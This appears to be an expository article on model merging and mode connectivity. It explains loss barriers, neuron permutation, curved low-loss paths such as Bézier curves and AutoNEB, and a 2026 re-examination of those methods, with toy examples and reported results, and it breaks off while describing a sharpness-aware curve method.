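# Finding one network for two tasks through low-loss paths between separately trained networks

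## Two trained networks as two points, and what a path between them means

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does some task well, such as reading handwritten digits or naming the animal in a photograph. Engineers mostly train one network per task, so they end up with several networks where one would take less storage and computation. Model merging is an attempt to build that one network from the weights of the existing ones. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis, adds two conditions that make the idea attractive: no additional training data, and little or no further training.

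Two networks with the same architecture can be treated as two points in the space of possible weights, and every point on a continuous path between them is also a network. Since about 2018, researchers have known that some of these paths keep the error low from end to end when both networks learned the same task. Merging networks that learned different tasks is harder, and researchers hope that a well-chosen path between them contains a network that can do both.

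### Weights as coordinates, training as descent

Most networks are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds another set of weights called biases, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to each result. The most common activation, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each output of a layer belongs to one unit, or neuron. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) collects all the matrices and biases into a single list of parameters. A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. Every possible setting of a network's weights is therefore a point in a space called weight space, which has one dimension per weight. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) counts about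 274,000 weights in ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in this research, and 14.7 million in VGG-16, another standard classifier.

The loss L(w) measures how badly the network with weights w does on the training data. It is the average over all examples of an error, such as the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. We can picture the loss as a height above weight space. The gradient ∇L(w) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training starts at a random point and repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way, downhill. Each step replaces w by w − η∇L(w), where the small number η is the learning rate.

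Sun and colleagues use a loss landscape with only two weights, v and w, and the loss (vw − 1)². The network multiplies an input of 1 by w and then by v, and the correct output is 1. At the starting point (2, 2), the loss is 9 and the gradient is 12 in each coordinate. One step with η = 0.05 leads to (1.4, 1.4), where the loss is 0.92, and further steps approach (1, 1), where the loss is zero. Training from (−2, −2) approaches (−1, −1) in the same way, and the loss there is also zero. The random starting point determines which of the two solutions training finds.

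A point like (1, 1) is a mode, meaning a point in weight space that training reaches and where the training loss is low. It lies in a long valley rather than an isolated pit. The zero-loss points are all the pairs with vw = 1, which form two curved valleys, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Large networks have far more room to move while keeping the loss low. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) constructs wide, flat regions around trained networks within which the outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly so. In a ReLU network with 64 units per layer, the weights could move about 300 times further along these flat directions than along ordinary ones before the outputs changed noticeably.

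### The straight line and the loss barrier

The simplest route between two modes w₁ and w₂ is the straight line

w(α) = (1 − α)w₁ + αw₂, with α running from 0 to 1.

The formula applies to each weight separately. At α = 0 it gives the first network, at α = 1 the second, and at α = ½ the plain average. Every value in between is a complete network that one can run and test. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the value interpolated between the two end losses:

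B(w₁, w₂) = max over α of { L(w(α)) − [(1 − α)L(w₁) + αL(w₂)] }.

*REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) uses this form. In practice, researchers test a few dozen evenly spaced values of α, 30 in the experiments of Frankle and colleagues, and take the worst.

Papers differ in what they subtract to measure a barrier. Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the two end values. Crisostomi does the same, but only for ends whose losses are about equal, where the choice hardly matters. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) subtracts the larger of the two end losses. The appendix of *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) prefers the interpolated baseline because, when the end losses differ, subtracting the mean counts part of that difference as a barrier. The choice becomes important when the two ends are good at different tasks,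 because their losses then differ greatly.

The barrier also measures only the worst point on the line. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) looked at the best point instead. They took pairs of very wide ResNet-20 networks, reordered the neurons of one to match the other, and found that moving a tenth of the way along the line raised test accuracy by about 0.18 percentage points on average. The gain was small but consistent across their pairs.

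Mode connectivity is the existence of a low-loss path, of any shape, between two modes. Linear mode connectivity is the special case in which the straight line between them is such a path, so the barrier is near zero. Frankle and colleagues measure classification error instead of loss and count a barrier under 2% as near zero. A path of any shape is naturally scored by its highest loss, so *Deep Model Fusion*, a survey by Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), defines the best path between two networks as the one whose maximum loss is lowest.

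The two notions can differ greatly, as the (vw − 1)² landscape shows. The points (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both have zero loss and lie in the same valley, since the loss stays at zero as v decreases from 10 to 0.1 with w equal to 1/v. But the loss at the midpoint of the straight line between them, (5.05, 5.05), is about 600. With 100 and 0.01 in place of 10 and 0.1, it is about 6.2 million. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) derive examples of this sort in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, showing that the barrier between zero-loss solutions can be arbitrarily high.

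There may also be no low-loss path of any shape. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must pass through a point where v is zero, and the loss there is exactly 1. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for networks without activations whose weight matrices are square and invertible. With l layers, the perfect settings fall into 2 to the power l − 1 separate pieces, and making the layers wider does not reduce the number. So it was reasonable to expect high barriers between real trained networks too. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), the common belief was that repeated training runs end in isolated optima, until path-finding experiments in 2018 found simple low-loss paths between them. A straight path, however, typically works only if the two networks shared their early training or if the neurons of one are first reordered to match the other, according to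 *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026).

### Why the average of two good networks is usually bad

Here is the smallest example in which neuron order does the damage. Network A has one input x, two ReLU units and one output. Its input weights are (1, −1) and its output weights are (1, −1), so

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

The first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. If the task is to return the input unchanged, A does it perfectly. Network B has the same two units in the other order, with input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), so it computes the same function.

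Now walk from A to B. At position α the input weights are (1 − 2α, −(1 − 2α)), and so are the output weights. The factor 1 − 2α comes in once from each layer, which gives

f(x) = (1 − 2α)²x.

A quarter of the way along the path, the network outputs a quarter of its input. At the midpoint all four weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the squared-error loss rises from 0 at A to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0 at B, even though A and B give the same output for every input.

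A curved route does not help here, since the first unit's input weight must go from 1 to −1. When it passes zero, that unit is dead, and a single remaining ReLU unit can serve only one side of the number line. For inputs spread evenly around zero, the loss on any route must therefore reach at least ½. But give both networks one spare unit with all its weights at zero, and a perfect route appears:

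1. Set the spare unit's input weight to 1, which changes nothing while its output weight is zero.
2. Shift the output weight of unit 1 gradually over to the spare unit.
3. Unit 1 now contributes nothing, so turn its input weight from 1 to −1 and shift unit 2's output weight over to it.
4. Turn unit 2's input weight from −1 to 1, and hand it the output weight that the spare unit has been holding.

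The network computes f(x) = x at every moment, and it becomes network B once the spare unit's input weight is back at zero. Zhao and colleagues cite a general theorem of this kind by Şimşek and colleagues (2021), who proved that adding one neuron per layer connects the reordered copies of a network that has no neurons to spare.

Reordering the neurons in a network's hidden layers leaves its function unchanged but ruins the average of its weights with another network's. Crisostomi counts the possible orders as the product of the factorials of the layer widths. For one hidden layer of 128 units, that gives more than 10²¹⁵ different points in weight space, all with the same function. Researchers who breed networks with evolutionary algorithms knew this as the competing conventions problem. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) recounts how mixing the weights of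 two parents with different neuron orders yields dysfunctional offspring.

The effect is just as clear in full-scale networks. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that even the line between two reordered copies of the same trained network tends to meet a high barrier. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Li and colleagues report an error close to 90% at the midpoint between two independently trained networks, which is what random guessing would score. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies 1,225 pairs of networks trained on a problem in number theory, with each network about 99% accurate by itself. No pair had a usable straight line between its two networks, and on average the worst network on the line was right only about 44% of the time.

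The plain average of two separately trained networks is usually bad, but there are exceptions. Very simple networks often pass the test, and *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) gives the example of LeNet-5 on handwritten digits. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) finds experimentally that plain averages improve steadily as the networks get wider, until they match the originals without any reordering.

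Matching the neurons solves only part of the problem, because two trained networks rarely contain exactly the same units. A first-layer unit's signal before the activation is linear in the weights, so its signal in the averaged network is the average of the two original signals, (X₁ + X₂)/2. If both signals have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the average has variance (1 + ρ)/2, which is ½ for uncorrelated signals. In the example of A and B, the signals x and −x have correlation −1, so the variance is zero.

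The activations of an averaged network vary less from input to input than those of the two original networks, which Jordan and colleagues call variance collapse. They found it in networks whose neurons they had already matched, and it seemed to get worse without matching. They report a typical correlation of only about 0.4 between matched units, which leaves an averaged unit with about 70% of the original variance. Because each layer feeds the next, seven successive losses of 30% would leave about 8%. Jordan and colleagues concede that this calculation is not rigorous beyond the first layer, but in VGG and ResNet50 networks they measured a more than tenfold drop in variance by the final layers. With so little variance, those layers give nearly the same signal for every input, and the network cannot tell the inputs apart.

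### What changes when the two networks learned different tasks

So far, both ends of the line have been good at the same task. In a simple example with two tasks, the network has two weights, x and y (x is now a weight, not an input). The loss on task 1 is L₁ = x², and the loss on task 2 is L₂ = (y − 1)². Training on task 1 produced w₁ = (0, 0), and training on task 2 produced w₂ = (1, 1). Each has zero loss on its own task and a loss of 1 on the other.

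| Weights | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ = (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| w₂ = (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| midpoint (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The average is mediocre at both tasks. The straight line does not pass through the point (0, 1), which is perfect at both. That point is a joint network, meaning a single set of weights that performs well on both tasks.

The loss barrier does not detect this. Along the line, the task 1 loss is α², which never rises above the interpolated value α, so the barrier on task 1 is zero. By symmetry, it is also zero on task 2. The barrier is still zero when measured from the larger end loss, but it is ½ when measured from the mean of the two end losses, even though the loss never exceeds the larger one. One cannot tell from any of these numbers whether the line contains a joint network, so with two tasks one has to check both losses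 at each point.

The useful path from w₁ to w₂ is low on task 1 up to some bend and low on task 2 after it. No path can be low on task 1 all the way, in any landscape, because w₂ itself has high loss on task 1. In this landscape the useful path runs from (0, 0) up to (0, 1) and then across to (1, 1). On the vertical segment L₁ stays at 0 while L₂ falls from 1 to 0, and on the horizontal segment L₂ stays at 0 while L₁ rises from 0 to 1. The bend lies on both segments, so both losses are low there, and the network at the bend is a joint network. Finding such a path therefore also finds a joint network. Conversely, a joint network supplies such a path if it can be reached from w₁ without losing task 1 and from w₂ without losing task 2.

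Three questions tend to run together in discussions of merging, and the answers can differ.

A joint network does not always exist. If the task 2 loss is changed to (x − 1)², both tasks depend on the same weight. One task needs x = 0 and the other needs x = 1, so no joint network exists, and the two losses always add up to at least ½. The answer also depends on how low the losses must be. If a loss of 0.25 on each task is acceptable, the midpoint, x = ½, counts as a joint network.

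The straight line between the two trained networks need not pass through a network that does both tasks, even when one exists. With the original losses, a joint network exists at (0, 1). Training on task 1 could have stopped at any point (0, a), and training on task 2 at any point (b, 1). The line between them goes through (0, 1) only if one of those two points is already (0, 1). Real low-loss regions have some width, which makes a crossing easier, but a line between two arbitrary points still has no particular reason to cross the place where the regions overlap. Knowing that the networks share a starting point helps. Suppose both began at (1, 0), and training on task 1 changed the weights by (−1, 0) while training on task 2 changed them by (0, 1). Adding the average of the two changes to the start gives the midpoint of the line, while adding both changes gives (0, 1) exactly. Task vectors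 use this idea of adding changes to merge copies of one pretrained model.

In the toy landscape, moving downhill on L₁ + L₂ from any starting point leads to the joint solution at (0, 1), but this isn't guaranteed in general. For example, the average of networks A and B above has all its weights at zero, where the gradient is also zero, so further training can't move it, although perfect networks exist on either side. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (2020) formalizes this difficulty for continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another and must still perform the earlier ones. Each task has a set of satisfactory weights, and a joint network lies where the sets overlap. Optimal continual learning is at least as hard as deciding whether the overlap is empty, which is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable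 time as the problem grows. This result concerns the worst case. Ordinary networks may be much easier, but only experiments can show whether they are.

### Output heads and joint training

Different tasks often need different numbers of outputs. If one network classifies digits into ten classes and another chooses among a hundred classes, their last layers differ in size even if all the earlier layers match. The usual solution is to split the network into a body, the early layers that turn the input into features both tasks share, and an output head for each task, the last layer or layers that turn those features into answers. In Crisostomi's notation, every task has its own classification head with its own number of classes. "One network for two tasks" then means one shared body plus two small heads. The points and paths are in the space of the body's weights, and the loss on each task is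 the loss with that task's head attached.

Separate heads make the problem easier because the network is told which head to use for each input. Crisostomi describes a more demanding ideal, a merged model that classifies over the union of two datasets, in this case MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. With one head for all twenty classes, the network must also work out which kind of image it has received, so results for the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

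Either is usually judged against joint training, also called multi-task training, which runs gradient descent on L₁ + L₂ using the data of both tasks at once. If this produces a network that is good at both tasks, then such a network exists. A failed run doesn't show that none exists, because the search may have missed it. Joint training needs both datasets in the same place at the same time and a training run of its own, which merging tries to avoid. Most authors are satisfied if a merged network comes close to joint training, but Li and colleagues aim for fused networks that keep the abilities of the originals and outperform it.

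Joint training also offers a check on the two-valley picture. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) used digit images with a different rotation for each task, and CIFAR-100 with its hundred classes split among tasks. One network learned the tasks in sequence, and a second network, from the same start, was trained on them jointly. The loss stayed low along the straight lines between the jointly trained network and the networks from the sequential run. These lines form the same kind of bent path as in the toy landscape, with the jointly trained network at the bend, but in networks of realistic size. The path depends on the shared start and on having trained the joint network first.

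## Curved paths between two networks trained on the same data

The networks in the rotated-digits experiment all shared one starting point. Networks with different random starting points are harder to connect because the straight line between them usually has a high barrier. In 2018 two groups independently reported that a curved path avoids this barrier when both networks learned the same data. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained a curve between the two networks directly. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a technique from computational chemistry. These paths join networks trained for one task, so they do not yield a network for two. But both groups offered a way to find low-loss paths between fixed endpoints in a space of millions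 of dimensions, which a search for a joint network also needs. A dispute arose in 2026 over how well the two methods work.

### Training a bend

Garipov and colleagues keep the two trained networks, w₁ and w₂, fixed and add a third weight setting θ of the same size. Training changes only θ, which determines the shape of a curve φ(t) running from w₁ at t = 0 to w₂ at t = 1. They used two shapes. The polygonal chain goes straight from w₁ to θ and then straight from θ to w₂:

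φ(t) = 2(tθ + (½ − t)w₁) for t from 0 to ½,

φ(t) = 2((t − ½)w₂ + (1 − t)θ) for t from ½ to 1.

The quadratic Bézier curve is smooth:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂.

The curve leaves w₁ in the direction of θ and arrives at w₂ from the direction of θ, but does not pass through θ. Its midpoint is ¼w₁ + ½θ + ¼w₂.

Training then goes as follows.

1. Put θ at the midpoint of the straight line.
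2. Draw a random t between 0 and 1 and compute the weights φ(t).
3. Run a small batch of training data through the network with those weights and compute the gradient of its loss, as in ordinary training.
4. Multiply the gradient by the coefficient of θ in the formula, which is 2t(1 − t) for the Bézier curve, and take a downhill step on θ.
5. Return to step 2 with a new t, until θ settles.

Because t changes at every step, training lowers the average loss over the curve, ℓ(θ) = ∫₀¹ L(φ(t)) dt, but does not directly lower the maximum loss along it.

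In the landscape (vw − 1)² from the first section, the endpoints (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but the midpoint of the line between them, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of 0.32. If a polygonal chain starts with its bend θ at this midpoint and the first draw is t = ½, the network at that point is θ itself. The gradient is 1.41 in each coordinate, so θ moves toward the origin. The loss along a chain that bends at (0.96, 0.96) never exceeds about 0.007.

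A batch-normalisation layer rescales each unit's signal using its mean and standard deviation, and at test time it uses averages of these collected during training. Those averages don't exist for an arbitrary point on the curve, so Garipov and colleagues compute them with one extra pass over the data for each point they test.

Building φ(t) takes little computation because it is a weighted sum of three lists of numbers. When training the curve, one pass over the data usually took less than 50% longer than in ordinary training. The two end networks must be trained first, and training the curve for as many passes as each of them then takes somewhat longer than a third training run.

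The table gives their test errors in percent. The columns for paths give the worst point on each path.

| Network and data | The two ends | Straight line | Bézier curve | One-bend chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.9 and 7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.6 and 5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.5 and 4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.4 and 29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 | 30.9 |

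The curves are nearly flat compared with the straight lines, with one exception. The chain for the Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra-wide layers, reaches 10.4% error, more than twice that of its ends, although every network on it classifies all the training images correctly. The procedure uses only the training loss, so it can't prevent this. The method also worked on a recurrent network that predicts the next word of a text. Its perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better, was about 79 at the ends, 616 at the worst point of the straight line and 84 at the worst point of a Bézier curve.

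Such a path might only re-express one function in different weights, and Garipov and colleagues show how to construct paths like that. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, they multiply the weight matrix of every layer by a factor s, and the bias of layer i by s to the power i. With n layers, all outputs shrink by the factor sⁿ, so the highest-scoring class stays the same however small s becomes. One can therefore move from w₁ almost to the origin and out again to w₂ at constant accuracy. The training loss rises steeply on the way because the network becomes less confident, so a path has to keep the loss low as well as the accuracy high.

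Trained curves pass through networks that make different mistakes. Averaging the predictions of several networks helps only if their mistakes differ. On CIFAR-100, averaging the predictions of a ResNet-164 at one end and the network 40% of the way along the curve gave no more errors than averaging the predictions of the two ends. So the networks on the curve are about as different from one end as the other end is. More than one such curve can connect the same two networks. Two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, trained with different random draws, had bends 29.6 apart in weight space, while the ends were 50 apart.

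### An elastic band of networks

Draxler and colleagues try to lower the highest loss on the path instead of the average loss. Their method, AutoNEB (automated nudged elastic band), comes from chemistry, where it finds the route with the lowest energy barrier between two stable arrangements of atoms. It represents the path as a chain of networks called pivots.

1. Place a few pivots at equal distances on the straight line between the two trained networks.
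2. At each pivot, compute the loss gradient and discard the part that points along the path. Move the pivot downhill by what is left, −(∇L − (∇L·τ)τ), where τ is a vector of length 1 pointing toward the neighbouring pivot with the higher loss.
3. Space the pivots out evenly again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for a thousand or more steps.
4. Measure the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbours. Where it rises well above the value interpolated between the two, insert a new pivot.
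5. Start the next cycle. There are 14 cycles, and the step size falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001.

The projection in step 2 is needed because pivots that followed the full gradient would slide down toward the two ends and leave the highest stretch of the path unsampled. The original technique holds the pivots apart with springs, but Draxler and colleagues found no spring stiffness that suited all their networks, so they re-space the pivots instead.

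A single AutoNEB run can still get stuck on a high-loss path, so the group adds detours. If the path from A to B has high loss but the paths from A to C and from C to B have low loss, the route can go through C, and its highest loss is the larger of the two paths' maximum losses. For each architecture, they trained ten networks from different random starts, connected one of them to all the others, and then repeatedly tried to replace the worst link. One AutoNEB run takes about as much computation as training the network once.

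For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the trained networks and 0.032 at the highest point of the paths, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. The test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. The barriers were higher on CIFAR-100, where the training loss for ResNet-56 rose from 0.043 to 0.298 and the test error from 30.3% to 32.4%. Deeper and wider networks generally had lower barriers. The networks at the ends of the paths were different from each other, since in the residual and densely connected architectures any two shared at most 70% of their misclassified images.

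These figures come from the final set of paths, after detours had replaced the worst links. They show what low-loss paths exist among ten networks, but they are weaker evidence of how likely a single run is to connect a given pair.

### Why spare units make a path

The path from network A to network B in the first section, which needed one spare unit, shows why such paths exist. It has seven straight segments, and the table gives the weights at the end of each.

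| Move | Input weights afterwards | Output weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| 1. Copy unit 1's input weight to the spare unit | (1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 0) |
| 2. Shift unit 1's output weight to the spare unit | (1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |
| 3. Turn unit 1's input weight around | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |
| 4. Shift unit 2's output weight to unit 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
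| 5. Turn unit 2's input weight around | (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| 6. Shift the spare unit's output weight to unit 2 | (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| 7. Set the spare unit's input weight to zero | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

Each odd-numbered move changes the input weights of a unit whose output weight is zero, so the change doesn't affect the network's output. Each even-numbered move transfers output weight between two units with identical input weights, so their total contribution stays the same. Draxler and colleagues describe the same procedure in a small network that computes the exclusive-or function, and note that an extra layer would work as well as an extra unit.

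*Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that any two ε-dropout-stable networks are joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds the larger of the two end losses by more than ε. A trained network is ε-dropout stable if, for each hidden layer, one can switch off at least half of the units in that layer and in every hidden layer above it, multiply the outputs of the remaining units by a common factor, and raise the loss by at most ε.

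The path works like the seven moves, with half a network in place of one unit.

1. Reduce network A to the half that suffices. This goes layer by layer from the top, alternating between changes to the output layer and changes to the inputs of units whose outputs have no effect.
2. Copy the essential half of network B into the units that A no longer uses. The output layer ignores these units, so nothing changes.
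3. Shift the output weights from A's half to B's half. During the shift the network's output is (1 − α)f_A + αf_B, where f_A and f_B are the outputs of the two halves.
4. Erase A's half, move B's units to their proper places by way of spare ones, and run step 1 backwards to restore the whole of B.

Step 3 requires a loss that is convex in the network's output, as the usual losses are. Convexity ensures that the loss of a mixture of two outputs is at most the larger of their separate losses.

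The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks, and extends to convolutional networks if whole channels are treated as units. It needs only one good half per network, so the networks don't have to be trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits without dropout and found them fairly stable in this sense. Their basic path needs more segments for deeper networks. Under the stronger assumption that noise injected into any layer barely affects the later ones, they prove that a path of ten straight segments exists at any depth. Both paths have more segments than the single-bend path of Garipov and colleagues, so the theory explains why paths exist but not why they can be so simple. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019)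 also uses the fact that stable networks are connected by low-loss paths, in a proof about the networks that ordinary training reaches when there are many more weights than the task needs.

Having more hidden units than a task needs does not guarantee a path. For any width, Kuditipudi and colleagues construct a dataset that a network with two hidden units can fit perfectly. A network of the chosen width can also fit it perfectly, but no zero-loss path connects some of its solutions. Connectivity is therefore a property of the solutions that training tends to find, rather than of all solutions.

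The construction also applies to the two-task problem. Suppose A learned task 1 and B learned task 2, and the loss of each rises by at most ε when it is reduced to half of its units. Placing the two halves side by side in one body, as in step 2, and connecting each task's output head only to its own half gives a joint network whose loss on each task is at most ε above that of the original. This shows that a joint network exists when both networks have enough spare units, although it consists of two small networks with no features in common. The construction fails if either task needs most of the units.

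### The 2026 re-examination

*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, by Yongding Tian and three colleagues, reports that neither of the 2018 methods reliably connects networks trained from different random seeds. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, including the starting weights.) It proposes a third method, which moves from one network to the other in thousands of small steps, each with four parts.

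1. Move the weights of selected layers a small fraction of the way toward the destination network. For ResNet-18 it was usually a thousandth of the remaining distance.
2. Rescale each moved layer to the variance it had at the start, W′ = W̄ + √(v/σ²)(W − W̄). Here W̄ is the mean of the layer's weights, σ² their variance after the move, and v the variance at the start. This prevents variance collapse.
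3. Train for a few steps, without momentum or weight decay, until the loss falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Rescale again. The result is the next point on the path.

Whether the walk succeeds depends largely on which layers move. Layers join the walk in order from input to output, and at the end all of them move together. When Tian and colleagues moved all the layers of a ResNet-18 together from the start, the walk hit a barrier and stalled. Without the retraining in part 3, the loss exceeded 4, and without the rescaling it rose to about 0.2.

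With every part of the algorithm in place, the highest training loss along the path for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 0.04. Retraining stopped at that same loss, so the figure partly reflects the chosen threshold. With more tuning and computation, they found a path that stayed below 0.006. They repeated the main experiments at least ten times with different pairs of networks, and the loss curves looked much the same each time. A variant of the algorithm that moves toward the origin of weight space instead can connect networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

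Finding the ResNet-18 path took 21 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and at least 3,584 passes over the training data, compared with 30 for training each of the two ends. The training loss stayed low along the path, but the test loss rose. Like the curve training of 2018, the walk uses only the training data, so a network in the middle can fit those examples as well as the ends do and still be worse on new images.

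Tian and colleagues also re-ran AutoNEB with its original code and settings. In four attempts to connect ResNet-20 networks, the highest training loss on the path was 0.52, 1.65, 0.54 and 1.54, compared with the published average of 0.032. Each attempt took more than six hours on the same kind of processor. Part of the gap may be because the published average was measured after detours through other networks, while the new runs connect single pairs. For anyone who has only two networks to connect, the new runs are the relevant ones, and they show that AutoNEB is unreliable.

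Tian and colleagues make a more serious criticism of Garipov and colleagues, concluding that the 2018 results concern networks that were already close together. The code released with the 2018 paper sets the random seed to 1 unless the user changes it. Following the instructions and running the training script twice therefore produces two networks with the same starting weights, which differ only because the random alterations to the training images are not seeded. Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks this way and compared them layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights pointing in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. The values ran from 0.45 to 0.98, so the networks were closely related. With a different seed, the similarity dropped below 0.08 in every layer. When they used the 2018 method to connect the two unrelated networks, the training loss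 on the path exceeded 1.15.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Garipov and colleagues write that they trained each pair from different random initialisations and ran all their curve-finding experiments in TensorFlow. The script with the fixed seed is in PyTorch, and a default in released code does not show how Garipov and colleagues produced the published networks. Tian and colleagues also call the curve method "FGE". In the 2018 paper, FGE (Fast Geometric Ensembling) is a separate technique that starts from one trained network, raises and lowers the learning rate in short cycles, and averages the predictions of the networks it passes through, without constructing a curve between two networks. The confusion affects one example that Tian and colleagues give, a pair of ImageNet networks that they say came from one pretrained model. The ImageNet experiment in the 2018 paper was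 an ensembling run, and the paper does not present it as a path between independent networks.

The failed VGG-16 connection is harder to dismiss, because it came from applying the method itself to unrelated networks. But it is only one pair, and repeated runs of the unchanged 2018 method on networks with different seeds would settle the question. Garipov and colleagues point to follow-up work by Gotmare and colleagues (2018), who applied the method to pairs trained with different batch sizes, optimisers and learning rates. Those pairs may still have shared a seed, so this work helps only a little.

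Language models provide better evidence. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models separately on five collections of text. They reordered and rotated the internal parts of one model to match another, then joined the pair with the one-bend polygonal chain. After this alignment, the barrier in validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) was 0.18 to 0.45 along the straight line and 0.01 to 0.06 along the bent path. So a single trained bend can remove most of a barrier between separately trained models, at least after alignment.

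There is little doubt that low-loss paths exist between unrelated networks. Tian and colleagues found such paths between ResNet-18 networks whose layers had similarities below 0.04. It is still unclear whether a path with a single bend, found with little compute, is enough when the two networks are unrelated and have not been aligned.

### Image generators, text matchers and different optimisers

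Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, which shares an author with the layer-by-layer study, extends the layer-by-layer walk to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions. Both needed changes to the method. The diffusion model is symmetric, with early layers connected directly to late ones, so the walk moves its layers in order from the outermost pairs to the innermost. For NanoCLIP, the walk alternates between two image layers and one text layer. Retraining uses the Adam optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately, because plain gradient descent could not keep the loss low over the longer distances.

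Along the new paths, the training loss stayed below 0.04 in the diffusion model and below 0.09 in NanoCLIP. AutoNEB's paths reached losses of 0.17 and 6.69 on the same models, and at the worst point on its AutoNEB path, NanoCLIP matched only 5% of the training pairs correctly. Finding the new paths took 59 and 77 hours on a high-end consumer graphics card.

The diffusion model's image quality was also checked by generating 1,000 images from each of 41 networks spaced along the path and computing their Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones. Networks in the middle of the path generally scored worse than those at the two ends, although their training loss was about the same. Low loss along the path is therefore a weaker guarantee of performance for generative models than for classifiers, whose loss and accuracy are more closely related.

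Zhang and colleagues tested whether the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, affects connectivity. They compared AdamW, the usual choice for language models, with the newer Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole so that no single direction dominates the update. Stable rank, roughly the number of directions in which a weight matrix acts with comparable strength, was about 61 in a layer of the AdamW model and 140 in the same layer of the Muon model. It rose steadily along the path from the AdamW model to the Muon model, while the evaluation loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 at the points they measured. Some networks on such paths also had lower loss on unfamiliar kinds of text than interpolating between the losses of the two ends would predict.

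Their theory concerns networks with one hidden layer. If the layer is wide enough, all the perfect solutions that satisfy one optimiser's built-in constraint on the size of the weights form a connected set. In a narrow network, there may be no low-loss path between solutions from different optimisers. They construct a dataset and a network with two hidden units in which any path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution must reach a squared-error loss of at least ½. As with networks A and B, the barrier exists because the network has too few units.

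### Low loss in a narrow valley

A path can have low loss at every point and still run along a ledge, with the loss rising steeply on either side. Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, train curves to avoid this. Their curve is a cubic Bézier with two trainable points, θ₁ and θ₂, so that the stretch near one end can take a different shape from the stretch near the other:

φ(t) = (1 − t)³w₁ + 3t(1 − t)²θ₁ + 3t²(1 − t)θ₂ + t³w₂.

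At each sampled t, they look for the network with the highest loss within a distance ρ of φ(t). They approximate it by φ(t) + ρg/‖g‖, where g is the loss gradient at φ(t). They then compute the gradient at this new network and use it to update θ₁ and θ₂, so each sampled point requires two gradient computations instead of one.

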